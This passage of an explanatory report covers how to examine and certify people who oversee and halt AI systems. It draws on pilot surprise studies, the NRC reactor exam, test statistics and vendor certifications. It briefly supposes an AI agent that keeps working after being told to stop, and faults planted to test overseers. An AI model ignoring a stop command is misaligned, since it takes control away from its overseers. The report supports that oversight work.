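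The study doesn't quite isolate surprise, because it did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) did check in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. They gave 20 airline pilots a briefing and practice in recovering from a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once knowing it was coming and once believing that a different experiment, about sensory illusions, had begun. The unexpected stall started while the pilots were looking away from the instruments to rate how sick they felt. Half of the pilots had the unexpected stall first.

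Landman and colleagues scored each recovery on four criteria, such as pushing the nose down before doing anything else. Of the 20 pilots, 14 met fewer criteria when surprised, including five who met three fewer, and the other six met the same number both times. The pilots had practised the manoeuvre shortly before, so surprise can disrupt even a fresh skill. Still, all of them recovered the aircraft without dramatic loss of height. The looking away may also have contributed to the lower scores, and thorough training might have made the pilots more resistant to surprise.

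Researchers distinguish surprise from startle, which is a reflex response to a sudden, intense stimulus such as a loud bang. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) reports that startle disrupts simple movements for about 3 seconds and complex ones for up to 10, and can impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* also links stronger startle to slower thinking in simulated flights. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive, so the absence of something expected can also cause it. It lasts longer when people have to revise their understanding of the situation. An overseer of an AI system is more likely to be surprised than startled, because an error such as a wrong number on a screen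 involves no sudden, intense stimulus. The exam therefore needs faults that contradict what the candidate has come to expect from the system, rather than loud alarms.

Examiners can hide the timing of a fault by choosing it at random and including some sessions with no fault. The NRC often prefers to trigger a fault when the plant reaches a certain state or the operator takes a certain action, instead of at a fixed minute. In the benefits office, a fault could begin after the caseworker's fortieth approval, so that fast and slow workers encounter it at the same point in their work.

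The NRC also warns that faults in quick succession can hide each other's effects, while long gaps cause undue stress because candidates are waiting for something to happen. That advice suits a test of how people respond to trouble, but a test of whether they stay alert during hours of routine needs the long gaps, so the two tests are better run on separate occasions. Assessors should also report each candidate's response to the first fault separately, because the candidate is on guard by the second. In takeover studies, drivers have responded faster the second time.

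### Scoring and debriefing

Four measures cover most of what an employer needs to know.

| Measure | How to record it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The share of faults that the candidate flags after they become visible | Counting a lucky flag raised before the fault began |
| Correct diagnosis | The candidate's short statement of what is wrong, made before any feedback | Demanding the root cause when the type of fault is enough |
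| Time to safe state | The time from the first visible sign to independent evidence that the harm has ended | Starting the clock only when the candidate reacts |
| Needless stops | The number of halts per hour of normal running | Leaving them out because they did no harm in the exam |

The test should score diagnosis separately because people can make mistakes at several stages. *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items* describes a test of 16 Boeing 737 pilots on emergency steps they were supposed to know by heart. The pilots made errors in identifying the failure, choosing the checklist and carrying out the steps. A single pass or fail would not have shown which of these skills needed more training.

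A candidate who never brings the system to a safe state should be scored as having exceeded the time budget. If assessors drop such cases from the average, a candidate who halts three systems quickly and never halts the fourth will appear faster than one who halts all four. Assessors should also report the four measures separately. In a combined score, a quick reaction could offset a wrong diagnosis, and the employer could not tell whether the candidate reacts quickly or diagnoses correctly.

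The debriefing should begin before anyone tells the candidate what the faults were. The assessor asks what the candidate noticed, when they noticed it, and why they acted, then goes through the log with them. The answers can show that a correct decision was luck, as when a caseworker halted the payment file because the screen looked slow. Debriefings can also expose faults in the workplace. If six of eight candidates miss the same alert because another window covers it, the office should move the alert before retraining anyone.

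Details of the scenarios should stay confidential until the last candidate has finished. Candidates for a reactor licence may not discuss their operating test with anyone who has not yet taken the same part, and they receive official results about 30 days after all the exams are complete.

### The exam for reactor operators

The NRC's exam is a mature example of testing people who have to take over when automatic systems are not enough. Candidates must pass both a written part and an operating test, so a high written score can't make up for poor handling of an emergency. The written pass mark is 80%, without rounding up, and candidates for a reactor operator's licence have six hours to complete that part. Candidates for a senior operator's licence answer 25 further questions and must also score at least 70% on those.

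The operating test starts with individual tasks, 15 for most candidates. Each has a defined end state and at least two critical steps that the candidate must get right. In one sample task, the candidate opens steam valves and then closes off a break in a steam line before two areas of the plant reach their maximum safe temperatures, about eight minutes after the alarms. Some tasks have a fixed time limit set by regulations or the plant's safety commitments, and candidates who exceed it fail the task. For the others, candidates get at least twice as long as the task took in trials.

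In four to six of the tasks, the normal procedure doesn't work, and the candidate has to recognise this and find an approved alternative. An exam for AI interveners should include such tasks. For example, the stop button could fail to respond, so the candidate has to revoke the agent's access instead.

Candidates then work as part of a crew in two or three simulator scenarios of roughly 60 to 90 minutes each. Every scenario includes at least one equipment failure that affects the crew after it has begun its emergency procedures, which shows whether the operators can change their plan. Examiners normally hold any questions until the scenario ends.

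Much of this is hard to reproduce for AI systems. Reactor exams rely on detailed plant procedures and on simulators of plants that change slowly. An AI provider may replace its model several times a year, and many deployers have no written procedures for an examiner to test. Even within the nuclear industry, the exam does not automatically transfer to new types of plant. In its interim guidance for those plants, the NRC notes that existing methods are based largely on jobs at today's large light-water reactors and research reactors. The NRC also planned to review how well its latest changes work, including its revised method for choosing the critical tasks. A body that certifies AI overseers should expect to revise its exam at least as often as the NRC does.

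### How many scenarios a test needs

A short exam will pass some weak candidates and fail some good ones by chance. Suppose there are ten equally difficult scenarios and the pass mark is nine. If a candidate succeeds in each with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of passing is:

P(pass) = p¹⁰ + 10p⁹(1 − p)

The first term is the chance of ten successes, and the second is the chance of exactly nine. A candidate who succeeds 70% of the time passes with probability 0.028 + 0.121, or about 15%. A candidate who succeeds 95% of the time fails about 9% of the time. The next table compares this rule with longer exams.

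| Pass rule | Chance of passing at 70% ability | At 80% | At 90% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 15% | 38% | 74% | 91% |
| 18 of 20 | 4% | 21% | 68% | 92% |
| 29 of 29 | Under 0.1% | 0.2% | 5% | 23% |
| 45 of 46 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 5% | 32% |

Lengthening the exam from 10 scenarios to 20 cuts the weakest candidate's chance of passing to about a quarter of what it was, without lowering the strongest candidate's chance.

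The rule of 29 comes from a stricter requirement. Suppose a certifying body wants to state with 95% confidence that a candidate succeeds at least 90% of the time. A candidate whose true success rate is exactly 90% passes n scenarios in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ. That probability must be at most 5%, which requires at least 29 scenarios. If the body allows one failure, it needs 46.

Requiring this kind of proof would exclude many good candidates. Someone who succeeds 95% of the time has only a 23% chance of getting through 29 scenarios without a failure. At 15 minutes each, the scenarios also take more than seven hours, and few certifying bodies will do this for every skill. A practical compromise is to test detection with 50 or 100 short items and reserve full emergency drills for a few faults that could do serious harm. The certificate should then state how many drills the holder completed,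 because a few successful halts are encouraging but only weak evidence that the holder will succeed the next time.

Retakes weaken any pass rule. A candidate with a 15% chance of passing on each attempt has a 39% chance of passing at least once in three, even without learning anything in between. The certifying body should therefore record the number of attempts and require further training before a retake.

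The calculations are also valid only if the scenarios are independent. Ten versions of the same fault are closer to one scenario than to ten, because a candidate who recognises the first will probably recognise the rest. Even a long, varied exam measures performance only in the replica, so whether scores predict performance at work is a separate question.

### Setting the pass mark

Certifying bodies commonly ask a panel of experts to set the pass mark. In the Angoff method, the panel first agrees on a description of a borderline candidate, someone only just good enough for the job. Each expert then estimates the probability that this candidate would succeed in each scenario. If five experts give 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 for one scenario, the average is 0.88. The pass mark is the sum of these averages over all the scenarios, which is the borderline candidate's expected score. Panels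 often discuss their differences, look at how real candidates performed and then estimate again.

If the averages for ten scenarios add up to 8.4, the body must set the pass mark at eight or nine. Lowering it from nine to eight raises the 70% candidate's chance of passing from 15% to 38% and reduces the 95% candidate's chance of failing from 9% to about 1%. If a weak overseer could cause serious harm, nine is the better choice, preferably with more scenarios so that fewer good candidates fail.

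The experts may be wrong about what a borderline candidate can do, particularly in a new job that few people have held for long. Another method is to give the exam to staff whom supervisors consider competent or not yet competent, and find the score that best separates the two groups. This relies on the supervisors' judgement, which may be based on little more than impressions.

Some limits should not be open to a panel's vote. The time budget sets the time limit for a halt, even if few candidates can meet it. If most competent staff fail, the employer needs an earlier alert or a faster control. The panel should also mark some scenarios as essential, so that nobody can pass after failing to stop the one fault that could ruin a family, even if they handle nine minor corrections well. Candidates need to know before the test how many needless stops they may make.

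### Individuals and teams

A credential belongs to one person, so at least part of the exam must measure what that person can do alone. But if halting a system on the job takes two people, one to notice the problem and another to approve the halt, an individual test leaves out the handover between them, so the employer should also test the team.

A team test can also show whether a second person adds anything. If two overseers each catch 70% of errors and work independently, together they should catch 91%. If each assumes the other is checking carefully, they may catch barely more than one would alone. An examiner can compare the pair's score with their separate scores on similar cases.

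The NRC's exam assesses individuals within a crew, and the later exams that operators take to keep their licence also assess the crew as a whole. If there are too few candidates for a full crew, other operators fill the remaining positions. If a candidate starts to make a mistake and a colleague corrects it, the mistake still counts against the candidate. If a candidate notices a colleague's error and does not correct it, the examiner may conclude that the candidate agreed with it. AI deployers could copy this with a colleague who follows a script, such as a manager who says the strange refusals are probably fine, so that the caseworker has to argue for halting the file.

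A team score applies only to the team that took the test. If an employer replaces one of two overseers, it can still rely on the remaining overseer's individual score, but not on the old pair's team score.

### How a test goes wrong

If scenarios leak, the test measures memory instead of judgement. Anyone who learns the details of an NRC exam in advance must sign a security agreement, and after that may not teach or coach the candidates. Plant staff may not hint at which topics will come up. The simulator can also reveal the exam, because it may store starting points, lists of planned malfunctions and recordings of trial runs, and screens elsewhere in the building may show a scenario live. An AI replica could leak scenarios in similar ways, through shared logs, test accounts with revealing names or a dashboard that colleagues can see.

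Scenarios will eventually leak if they stay the same. The NRC limits how many tasks an exam may reuse from earlier exams and requires some to be new or substantially changed. A certifying body can also check for leaks. If June candidates do much better than March candidates on old scenarios but no better on new ones, the old scenarios have probably leaked.

If every session contains a dangerous fault, a candidate who halts the system in the first minute can appear to detect every fault and get an excellent time. Assessors can expose this strategy by including sessions without faults and unusual cases that are correct, such as a large payment to a family with seven children. They should also ignore any halt made before the fault was visible. But they should not penalize needless halts so heavily that candidates hesitate when a halt is necessary.

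The replica may also behave differently from the live model. The provider may have updated the model since the examiner made the recordings, or the replica may respond faster because nobody else is using it. Injected faults may be cruder than real ones, so candidates learn to look for obvious nonsense even though the live system's mistakes are plausible. The NRC forbids examiners to alter the simulator's underlying model to get the effect they want, and considers it harmful to train people on events that appear to break the laws of physics. The equivalent for an AI replica is to take faults from the model's past errors wherever possible.

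An employer can check the replica by having experienced overseers do routine work on it. If they normally override 3% of outputs but override 10% of ordinary cases in the replica, either the replica differs from their real work or they are behaving differently because they know it is a test. The certificate should name the model version and interface the candidate used. When the provider changes either, the employer can rerun a few scenarios on the new version to see whether the faults still look the same and the stop control still works.

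## Checking whether a certificate predicts performance

A good score in a replica is useful to an employer only if people who score well there also do better at work. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (a joint publication of AERA, APA and NCME, associations for educational research, psychology and measurement) is the usual American reference on how to show this. Under its opening chapter, *Validity*, test developers must supply evidence for each intended use, and test users must judge that evidence in their own setting. A bank that uses an overseers' certificate to pick emergency interveners is putting it to a new use, and must find the evidence for that use itself.

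### What a certifying body should be able to show

The content of the exam should match the job. The credentialing body should be able to trace each scenario to the job analysis, and experts in the work should have judged whether the scenarios represent its important tasks. An exam can fall short by omitting one of those tasks, for example if it contains plenty of wrong outputs but no stop control to operate. Evidence about content is comparatively easy to collect, and many licences have little other evidence behind them. However, experts can be wrong about which abilities matter at work.

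Results should also be consistent. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, quote the Standards: "the consistency of decisions on whether to certify is of primary importance". One measure is the share of candidates who would get the same result on a second, equivalent exam. On the earlier exam with ten scenarios and a pass mark of nine, a candidate who succeeds in 90% of scenarios passes 73.6% of the time. The chance of that candidate getting the same result twice is 0.736² + 0.264², or about 61%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

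Forty candidates a year are too few to estimate a new credential's consistency precisely. Margolis and colleagues suggest that, in the interim, small programmes could show that they observe each important skill often enough.

When people score the exam, different examiners should give similar marks. To check this, the certifying body can have two examiners score the same recordings without seeing each other's marks, then report how far their agreement exceeds chance. Examiners also need to apply the right criteria, since they can agree on a wrong score. In a drill on halting an AI system, for example, they might all give a confident speaker too much credit for a vague diagnosis.

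Scores should not depend on traits irrelevant to the job, such as a candidate's native language. If a warehouse overseer works with short messages in Polish but has to explain faults in written English in the exam, a low score may reflect poor English rather than poor oversight. A gap between native speakers and others does not prove that the exam is flawed, because the groups may differ in oversight skill, so the certifying body has to look for the cause. It can check whether one group does worse on particular questions than candidates with similar overall scores, or rewrite wordy scenarios in plain language and see whether the gap closes. The exam should test fluency in the working language when the job requires it, as it does for content moderators and for interveners who must persuade a manager by phone.

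Finally, scores should relate to later performance. This is the evidence employers most want and the hardest to get.

### Why later performance is hard to study

Serious interventions are rare. Suppose 200 certified overseers each face one every five years, or 40 a year in total. Suppose also that the lower-scoring half fail in 20% of these cases and the higher-scoring half in 10%. That difference would matter a great deal, but a study would need about 200 interventions in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Collecting all 400 would take ten years, and the employer would probably have replaced the AI system several times by then.

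Injected faults shorten the wait. At the earlier rate of 20 faults per overseer in ten working days, the same 200 people produce 4,000 observations in two weeks, although they carry less information than 4,000 independent observations because each person contributes 20. Injected faults mostly test whether people notice and correct wrong outputs. An employer would still need unannounced drills some months after the exam to learn whether exam scores predict successful halts.

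People who fail a licensing exam never get to do the work, so nobody can compare them with those who passed. Margolis and colleagues therefore call the ideal evidence impossible to obtain for licences, though feasible for voluntary certifications. Most people who oversee AI systems need no licence, so certifying bodies could still collect this evidence, unless employers start to hire only certificate holders.

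Results at work also depend on the team and the interface. In the earlier refund example, giving the employee authority in advance raised the chance of success from 80% to 92% without any change in skill. If the employers that pay for certification are also the ones that delegate authority, certified staff will do better even if the exam measures nothing useful. A fair comparison needs certified and uncertified people using the same interface, under the same approval rules and on similar shifts.

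The measure of later performance can be poor. For example, supervisors may give higher ratings to people they know are certified. Michael Kane, a leading theorist of validity, gives little weight to correlations with later measures because anyone who relies on one must also show that the later measure is valid.

### Range restriction

Range restriction occurs when the people in a study differ less in their scores than the candidates the test is meant for, and it makes a good test look weak. If an employer hires only people with high scores, it never sees how the others would have performed, and the score differences among those it hired may be too small to matter much.

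A correlation of 0 means that scores have no straight-line relationship with performance, and 1 means that they predict it perfectly. Suppose the correlation would be 0.50 among all candidates, but only the top-scoring half get the job. If scores follow a bell curve, the spread in this half is about 60% of the original spread, and the correlation within it falls to about 0.33. A standard formula reverses the effect, where r is the correlation in the restricted group and u is the spread among all candidates divided by the spread in that group:

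r(all candidates) = r × u ÷ √(1 + r²(u² − 1)) = 0.33 × 1.66 ÷ √(1 + 0.33² × (1.66² − 1)) ≈ 0.50

The formula assumes that the relationship above the pass mark continues in a straight line below it. If very low scorers make dangerous mistakes that nobody above the pass mark makes, the formula can't reveal this.

The correction is also easy to misuse. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that earlier summaries of hiring research took the correction from studies that tested applicants and followed them up, then applied it to every study. But about 80% of the studies had tested current employees, whose scores are usually much less restricted. If the 0.33 in the example came from staff hired without the test, it would already be roughly right, and correcting it to 0.50 would exaggerate the value of the test. Sackett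 and colleagues recommend correcting only with a sound basis for estimating the restriction.

A better remedy is to observe people who failed, or would have failed. The National Research Council's *Testing Teacher Candidates* (2001) points out that some American teachers who fail licensing tests still teach, in private schools or on emergency licences. Researchers could also compare teachers hired before and after a state raised its pass mark, or teachers from states with different pass marks for the same test.

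A body that certifies AI overseers can test whether its exam predicts performance before the credential affects anyone's job. All current overseers at several employers take the exam and keep working, and nobody at their workplaces sees the scores. Six months later, the body compares the scores with how well each person handled injected faults. If a result suggests immediate danger, such as an overseer who can't find the stop control, the body should tell the employer at once, even if doing so weakens the study.

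### What a pass tells an employer

Suppose 1,000 people take an exam and half of them are competent. A selective exam that passes 80% of the competent candidates and 30% of the rest certifies 400 competent people and 150 incompetent ones. The share of competent people rises from 50% among candidates to about 73% (400 ÷ 550) among certificate holders. A lenient exam that passes 98% of the competent candidates and 92% of the rest certifies 490 competent people and 460 incompetent ones. The share then rises only to about 52%, so hiring a certificate holder is almost no better than choosing a candidate at random.

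In general, if b is the share of candidates who are competent, s the share of competent candidates who pass and f the share of the others who pass:

Share of competent people among those who pass = b × s ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

A pass rate is a poor way to judge an exam. The selective exam passes 55% of candidates and the lenient one passes 95%. The table adds two exams with the same pass rates. One is a lottery that passes 55% of candidates whatever their ability. The other passes 95%, and people take it after a thorough course, when 96% of them are already competent.

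| Exam | Competent before | Competent who pass | Others who pass | Pass rate | Competent among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 50% | 80% | 30% | 55% | 73% |
| Lottery | 50% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 50% |
| Lenient | 50% | 98% | 92% | 95% | 52% |
| After a thorough course | 96% | 98% | 20% | 95% | 99% |

A pass rate depends on both who the candidates are and how well the exam separates the competent from the incompetent, and an outsider can't tell how much each contributes. The lottery is useless, but its low pass rate makes it look demanding. The exam after the course cuts the share of incompetent people from 4% to less than 1%, even though its high pass rate makes it look too easy.

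A certifying body can estimate the pass rates of competent and incompetent candidates by giving the exam to groups whose ability it already has reason to know. Overseers with a good record on injected faults can represent competent candidates, and office workers with no training in the system can represent incompetent ones. The National Research Council describes a similar comparison from 1986, in which researchers at the University of Kansas gave a test of professional teaching knowledge to students of education and students of other subjects. Complete beginners are easier to tell from experts than borderline candidates are, so this method makes an exam look more accurate than it is. But if 92% of beginners pass, the employer can conclude without further study that the certificate is almost no evidence of skill.

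### Canadian doctors and later complaints

Medicine has unusually good data on later performance because regulators record complaints. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) studied all 3,424 doctors who took Canada's clinical skills exam between 1993 and 1996 and obtained licences in Ontario or Quebec. The exam had 20 cases, with trained people playing the patients. Regulators retained 696 complaints as valid up to 2005, which covered the doctors' first 2 to 12 years in practice, and 17.1% of the doctors had at least one.

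Doctors with communication scores in the lowest quarter had 4.26 retained complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 for those in the highest quarter. After adjustment for sex, specialty, country of training and province, the lowest quarter's rate was 52% higher. The next table compares the communication score with other scores from the same practical exam and from a written exam the doctors also took. It gives the change in the complaint rate for a score two standard deviations lower, roughly the gap between a good candidate and a weak one.

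| Score | Exam | Change in retained complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Practical | +38% |
| Taking a history and examining the patient | Practical | None detected |
| Diagnosis and management | Practical | None detected |
| Multiple-choice knowledge | Written | +25% |
| Clinical decision-making | Written | +51% |

The communication score still predicted complaints after the researchers took the written decision-making score into account, so the practical exam added predictive information that the written score didn't provide. But the communication score would be a poor way to predict what an individual doctor will do, since doctors outside the lowest-scoring quarter received 460 of the 696 complaints.

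The communication score came from only three or four cases, and its reliability was about 0.41, where 1 means no measurement error. With a standard deviation of 91 points, the typical error was 91 × √(1 − 0.41), or about 70 points, while the middle half of the doctors' scores fell within a 118-point range. This error probably made the relationship look weaker than it was. Tamblyn and colleagues recommend using about 10 to 14 cases for a pass-or-fail decision on communication.

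Range restriction was less of a problem than usual because the exam was new, and 52 doctors who never passed it still obtained licences during the transition. However, the researchers could not trace 8.6% of exam takers, and this group had lower scores. They also did not know the doctors' strongest language or the language of the exam. Less fluent doctors may have scored lower and attracted more complaints, in which case the score partly measured fluency. The organisation that ran the exam helped fund the study, and some of its staff were co-authors.

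Longer observation can also identify people likely to have trouble. *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice* (Han, Hamstra and colleagues, 2023) followed 9,340 American doctors. Doctors rated below the graduation target for professionalism and communication in their last year of training were more likely to receive patient complaints in their first year of practice. An employer could combine an exam result with structured ratings from an overseer's first months under supervision.

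Studies of voluntary certification report larger differences. Margolis and colleagues, one of whom works for the board that certifies American specialists in internal medicine, cite research in which certified specialists in that field were five times less likely to face disciplinary action than uncertified ones. In another study, heart-attack patients had 19% lower mortality when a certified doctor treated them. Conscientious doctors may be more likely to seek certification, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the exam.

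### Work samples and knowledge tests

Candidates carry out part of the job in a work-sample test and answer questions about it in a job-knowledge test. In a widely cited 1998 summary, Schmidt and Hunter estimated the correlation with overall job performance at 0.54 for work samples and 0.48 for knowledge tests. Sackett and colleagues revised these estimates to 0.33 and 0.40. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, about 61% of people with above-average work-sample scores are also above-average performers, compared with 63% for knowledge tests and 50% for a test that predicts nothing. Results vary too much between studies for the gap between the two averages to justify preferring knowledge tests everywhere.

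This still counts against assuming that a realistic drill must predict performance better than a written test. The Canadian results do too, since the best predictor was a written test of 36 to 40 clinical problems. Its questions covered only the critical decisions, where a mistake could affect the patient. Choosing the decisions that people get wrong may therefore matter more than realism. Margolis and colleagues likewise warn that realism does not guarantee validity. They suggest that, for testing whether medical students can interpret heart sounds, a multiple-choice question with audio may work as well as a simulated examination and take less effort.

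Overall job performance mostly reflects ordinary days. An overseer who performs excellently overall may never have halted anything, so this measure provides no evidence about emergencies. A sensible exam would use many short written problems about decisions that past overseers got wrong, and reserve drills for abilities that a candidate can show only by acting, such as reaching a working stop control from home.

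Practical tests do not automatically avoid fairness problems either. In the same data, the average gap between Black and White test-takers was 0.67 standard deviations on work samples and 0.54 on knowledge tests, though the knowledge figure comes from people already in the job. Years of experience are a poor substitute for either kind of test, because they correlated only 0.07 with performance.

### Questions for a certifying body

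*Standards for Accreditation of Testing Programs* (2017), from Buros, an American centre that evaluates tests, calls for a programme to document its case for validity, state the limits of its credential and warn users about inappropriate uses. A buyer or regulator can ask for all of this in writing, with the supporting evidence.

| Question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|
| What may an employer conclude from a pass? | The role, the AI system and its version, and uses the certificate does not support |
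| Where did the scenarios come from? | A job analysis, ratings by people who do the work, and a list of important tasks the exam leaves out |
| How many candidates would get the same result on a second exam? | An estimate for candidates near the pass mark, or, in a small programme, the number of observations of each skill |
| How often do examiners agree? | Agreement beyond chance on recordings that two people scored separately, and a rule for settling differences |
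| Who passes? | Separate pass rates for proven overseers and untrained people, and for first attempts and retakes |
| Do scores predict performance at work? | The sample size, the number lost to follow-up, the outcome measure, whether supervisors knew the scores, and correlations before and after any correction |
| Do native speakers do better? | Results by language group, an investigation of any gap, and changes to questions that caused it |
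| What finding would make you change the exam? | A specific result, the date of the next check, and an example of a past change |

A new credential cannot yet have data on how its holders later perform, and a buyer should not reject it for that reason alone. But the certifying body should have a study under way and have committed to publishing the result by a stated date, even if it is unfavourable. The body has much less excuse for not knowing how many untrained people pass its assessment, because it could find out in a week.

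## Vendor-run certification compared with independent assessment

The company that sells an AI system usually knows more than anyone else about how it fails, but also earns more when customers trust it. An independent certifying body has less reason to want an easy exam, but may know only about faults that have become public. Surgery and aviation have tried both arrangements for longer, and both have sometimes failed.

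### What the AI companies' certificates test

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon award credentials for work with their AI products. They designed the credentials described here for people who use or build AI systems, not for people who have to oversee them.

OpenAI's free courses are the least demanding. They take between 30 minutes and three hours, and a learner earns a badge by scoring 80% on a quiz of 10 to 20 questions drawn from a bank of 50. Anyone who fails can try again with a new selection. A learner who knows the answers to 35 of the 50 questions and gets the rest wrong has a 36% chance of passing a ten-question quiz on one attempt, and a 74% chance of passing at least once in three attempts without learning anything in between. OpenAI says that these badges are not certifications, a disclosure that many sellers of training do not make.

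When OpenAI (2025) launched the first courses in its own certification programme, it said it wanted to certify 10 million Americans by 2030 and had brought in ETS, a large testing organisation, to help with the quality of measurement. For now, the version inside ChatGPT is open by invitation to companies and educational institutions. Learners take courses and assessments on Coursera, an online course platform. Some assessments are role plays that end with a score and an AI-generated feedback summary. A role play could test whether a learner challenges a wrong answer, though OpenAI's description includes no such task.

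Anthropic's *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work* (2026) reports that more than 36,000 consultants have earned a certification since March. Candidates prove their identity, then take a 120-minute closed-book exam supervised by the testing company Pearson. Anthropic admits only people from its partner firms, so a bank that buys Claude but is not a partner cannot certify its own overseers this way. The exams are available only in English and candidates may not use translation tools, so a consultant who works entirely in Portuguese could fail for reasons unrelated to the job.

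The next table compares four supervised exams for people who design or build AI agents and applications.

| Exam | Length | Format | Valid for | Topic closest to intervening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Certified Architect – Foundations | 120 minutes | Multiple choice, with one or several right answers | 1 year | When software should pass a case to a person |
| Google Professional Agentic Architect | 120 minutes, plus practical labs | 50–60 multiple-choice questions, then labs | 1 year | Troubleshooting agents that get stuck in loops |
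| Microsoft Agentic AI Business Solutions Architect | 100 minutes | Questions, possibly with interactive tasks | 1 year | Monitoring agents |
| AWS Generative AI Developer – Professional | 180 minutes | 75 questions with one or several right answers | 3 years | Troubleshooting and monitoring applications |

All four certifications are mainly about building and running systems. Google Cloud's *Professional Agentic Architect Certification exam guide* covers the design of safeguards, including points at which a person has to approve an action. Microsoft's *Study guide for Exam AB-100* covers monitoring, testing, security and audit trails. Neither guide lists halting a system. According to *Lessons from the Anthropic Architect exam*, a test-taker's account, most of Anthropic's curriculum is about wrapping models in fixed checks and escalating cases to people. A certified architect may therefore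 know where an approval step belongs without an examiner having watched them refuse an approval.

Google Cloud's *Professional Agentic Architect* exam has a written part followed by labs that test whether candidates can build and code, which is closer to real work than a questionnaire. Microsoft says only that its exam may have interactive components. Google Cloud's *Generative AI Leader*, by contrast, is a 90-minute multiple-choice exam for people in any job, with or without technical experience. Certification lasts three years.

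Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, lists its developer exam at $300. Its scoring rules let a good result in one section offset a bad one in another, so a candidate who does poorly on troubleshooting can still pass. This would not make sense in an exam for emergency interveners. AWS has also added human-oversight workflows to its revised exam for solutions architects, but it describes them as something the candidate designs.

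Renewal is usually less demanding than the first exam. Anthropic and Microsoft use free online assessments, and Anthropic's is unsupervised. AWS's *Recertification* policy requires holders to pass the current exam, but for at least two specialist certifications AWS also offers a one-year extension through training on its paid platform.

### Amazon's practical tests

AWS's microcredentials are the closest thing to a test of intervention. Amazon says its certifications show a grasp of concepts, while microcredentials show that someone can perform a task. Candidates must fix a problem in a real AWS account, and there are no multiple-choice questions. According to AWS, candidates for the Agentic AI Demonstrated microcredential complete timed challenges that include repairing AI agents and the filters that restrict them.

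A second microcredential covers incident response. Candidates must identify, contain and remedy common security incidents, according to AWS, which now offers all four of its microcredentials for free. Containing an incident is much like bringing an AI agent to a safe state, since both require someone to cut off access before the damage spreads and then check that it has stopped. But AWS tests agent repair and incident containment separately, the incidents are ordinary security breaches, and neither test requires candidates to stop an agent that keeps working after being told to stop.

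Supervision is the weak point. In a talk reproduced in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Ike Ogbo of the AWS certification team said that the first two microcredentials last 90 minutes and that candidates take them at home with nobody watching. An employer therefore can't be sure that the candidate did the work, rather than another person or an AI system. The employer could solve this cheaply by having staff take the test in the office.

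No AI company appears to have published a study of whether people who score well on its exams do better at work. The companies do offer some evidence about exam content. Anthropic says that subject experts designed its exams to reflect real tasks, and Ogbo said AWS scored its microcredentials as rigorously as its certifications. Ogbo also hoped to have data from candidates and hiring managers by the next talk. For now, buyers must rely on the companies' descriptions of their own exams.

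### What vendors know

Vendors still have a strong case for running exams themselves. They see failures across thousands of customers, while a hospital or benefits office sees only its own. They can use their logs to find which errors are common and which ones people tend to miss. They can also put faults into the real product, as Anthropic did in its experiment with planted dangerous commands. An outside examiner could hardly have run that experiment without the company's help.

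An examiner's ignorance of some faults can make candidates look much better than they are. Suppose an AI system has ten equally common types of failure and an outside body knows of six. Candidates practise those six and learn to catch 90% of them, but catch only 40% of the other four types. The exam puts their catch rate at 90%. At work it would be:

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%

A vendor that tested all ten types would have found the true figure. It would also know when a new model was coming and could revise the exam before release, while an outside body would start work after customers had switched.

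Vendors have made little use of these advantages so far. Their certificates stay valid for one to three years, during which a vendor may replace its model several times. Most of their exam questions also have fixed answers and could be written without access to logs.

### What vendors gain

Anthropic's main interest in certification is that certified consultants help customers adopt Claude, which is worth far more than exam fees. Even if all 36,000 of its certified consultants had each paid $125, the fees would total $4.5 million, whereas Anthropic put $100 million into its partner network when the network launched in March.

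Partner firms have an interest in high pass rates too. To reach the top tier of Anthropic's network, a firm needs 1,000 certified practitioners, as well as customers and public endorsements. Ten large firms have promised to certify 200,000 people between them, including 50,000 at Accenture and 30,000 at PwC. Anthropic says the exams have to be rigorous because the number of certified staff affects a firm's standing. That is true, but it also means a stricter exam would make it harder for Anthropic's best customers to meet their certification targets. Anthropic's announcement gives the number of people who passed but not the number who failed.

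None of this proves that the exams are easy. Anthropic makes candidates wait 14 days after a first failure, 30 after a second and 90 after a third, which works against certifying as many people as possible. Incompetent consultants would also damage its reputation. But concern for reputation gives a vendor more reason to prevent failures that customers notice. A customer will complain if a consultant's application crashes, but may never find out that an overseer approved wrong credit decisions for a year, so the vendor has less reason to test for that kind of error.

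Vendors may also prefer exam questions about using the product to questions about doubting it. About four-fifths of the skills listed in the solution-design section of Microsoft's study guide name a Microsoft product, such as designing connectors for Copilot in Dynamics 365 Sales. These skills are useful to an architect, but an overseer needs to recognise when Copilot's sales forecast is wrong, and someone who has spent weeks learning what the product can do may be slower to suspect it.

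### Surgical robots

Intuitive Surgical makes the da Vinci, a robot whose instruments a surgeon controls from a console. The company trains surgeons to use it, and each hospital decides which of them may operate. In 2008 Scott Bildsten, a urologist in Washington State, used a da Vinci to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. Bildsten had completed Intuitive's training and had done two robotic operations with an experienced surgeon watching, and Taylor's operation was his first without one.

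Intuitive had advised surgeons to begin with patients who were not obese and had not had abdominal surgery. Taylor had a body mass index of 39 (obesity starts at 30) and had already had several abdominal operations. Taylor had serious complications and died four years later.

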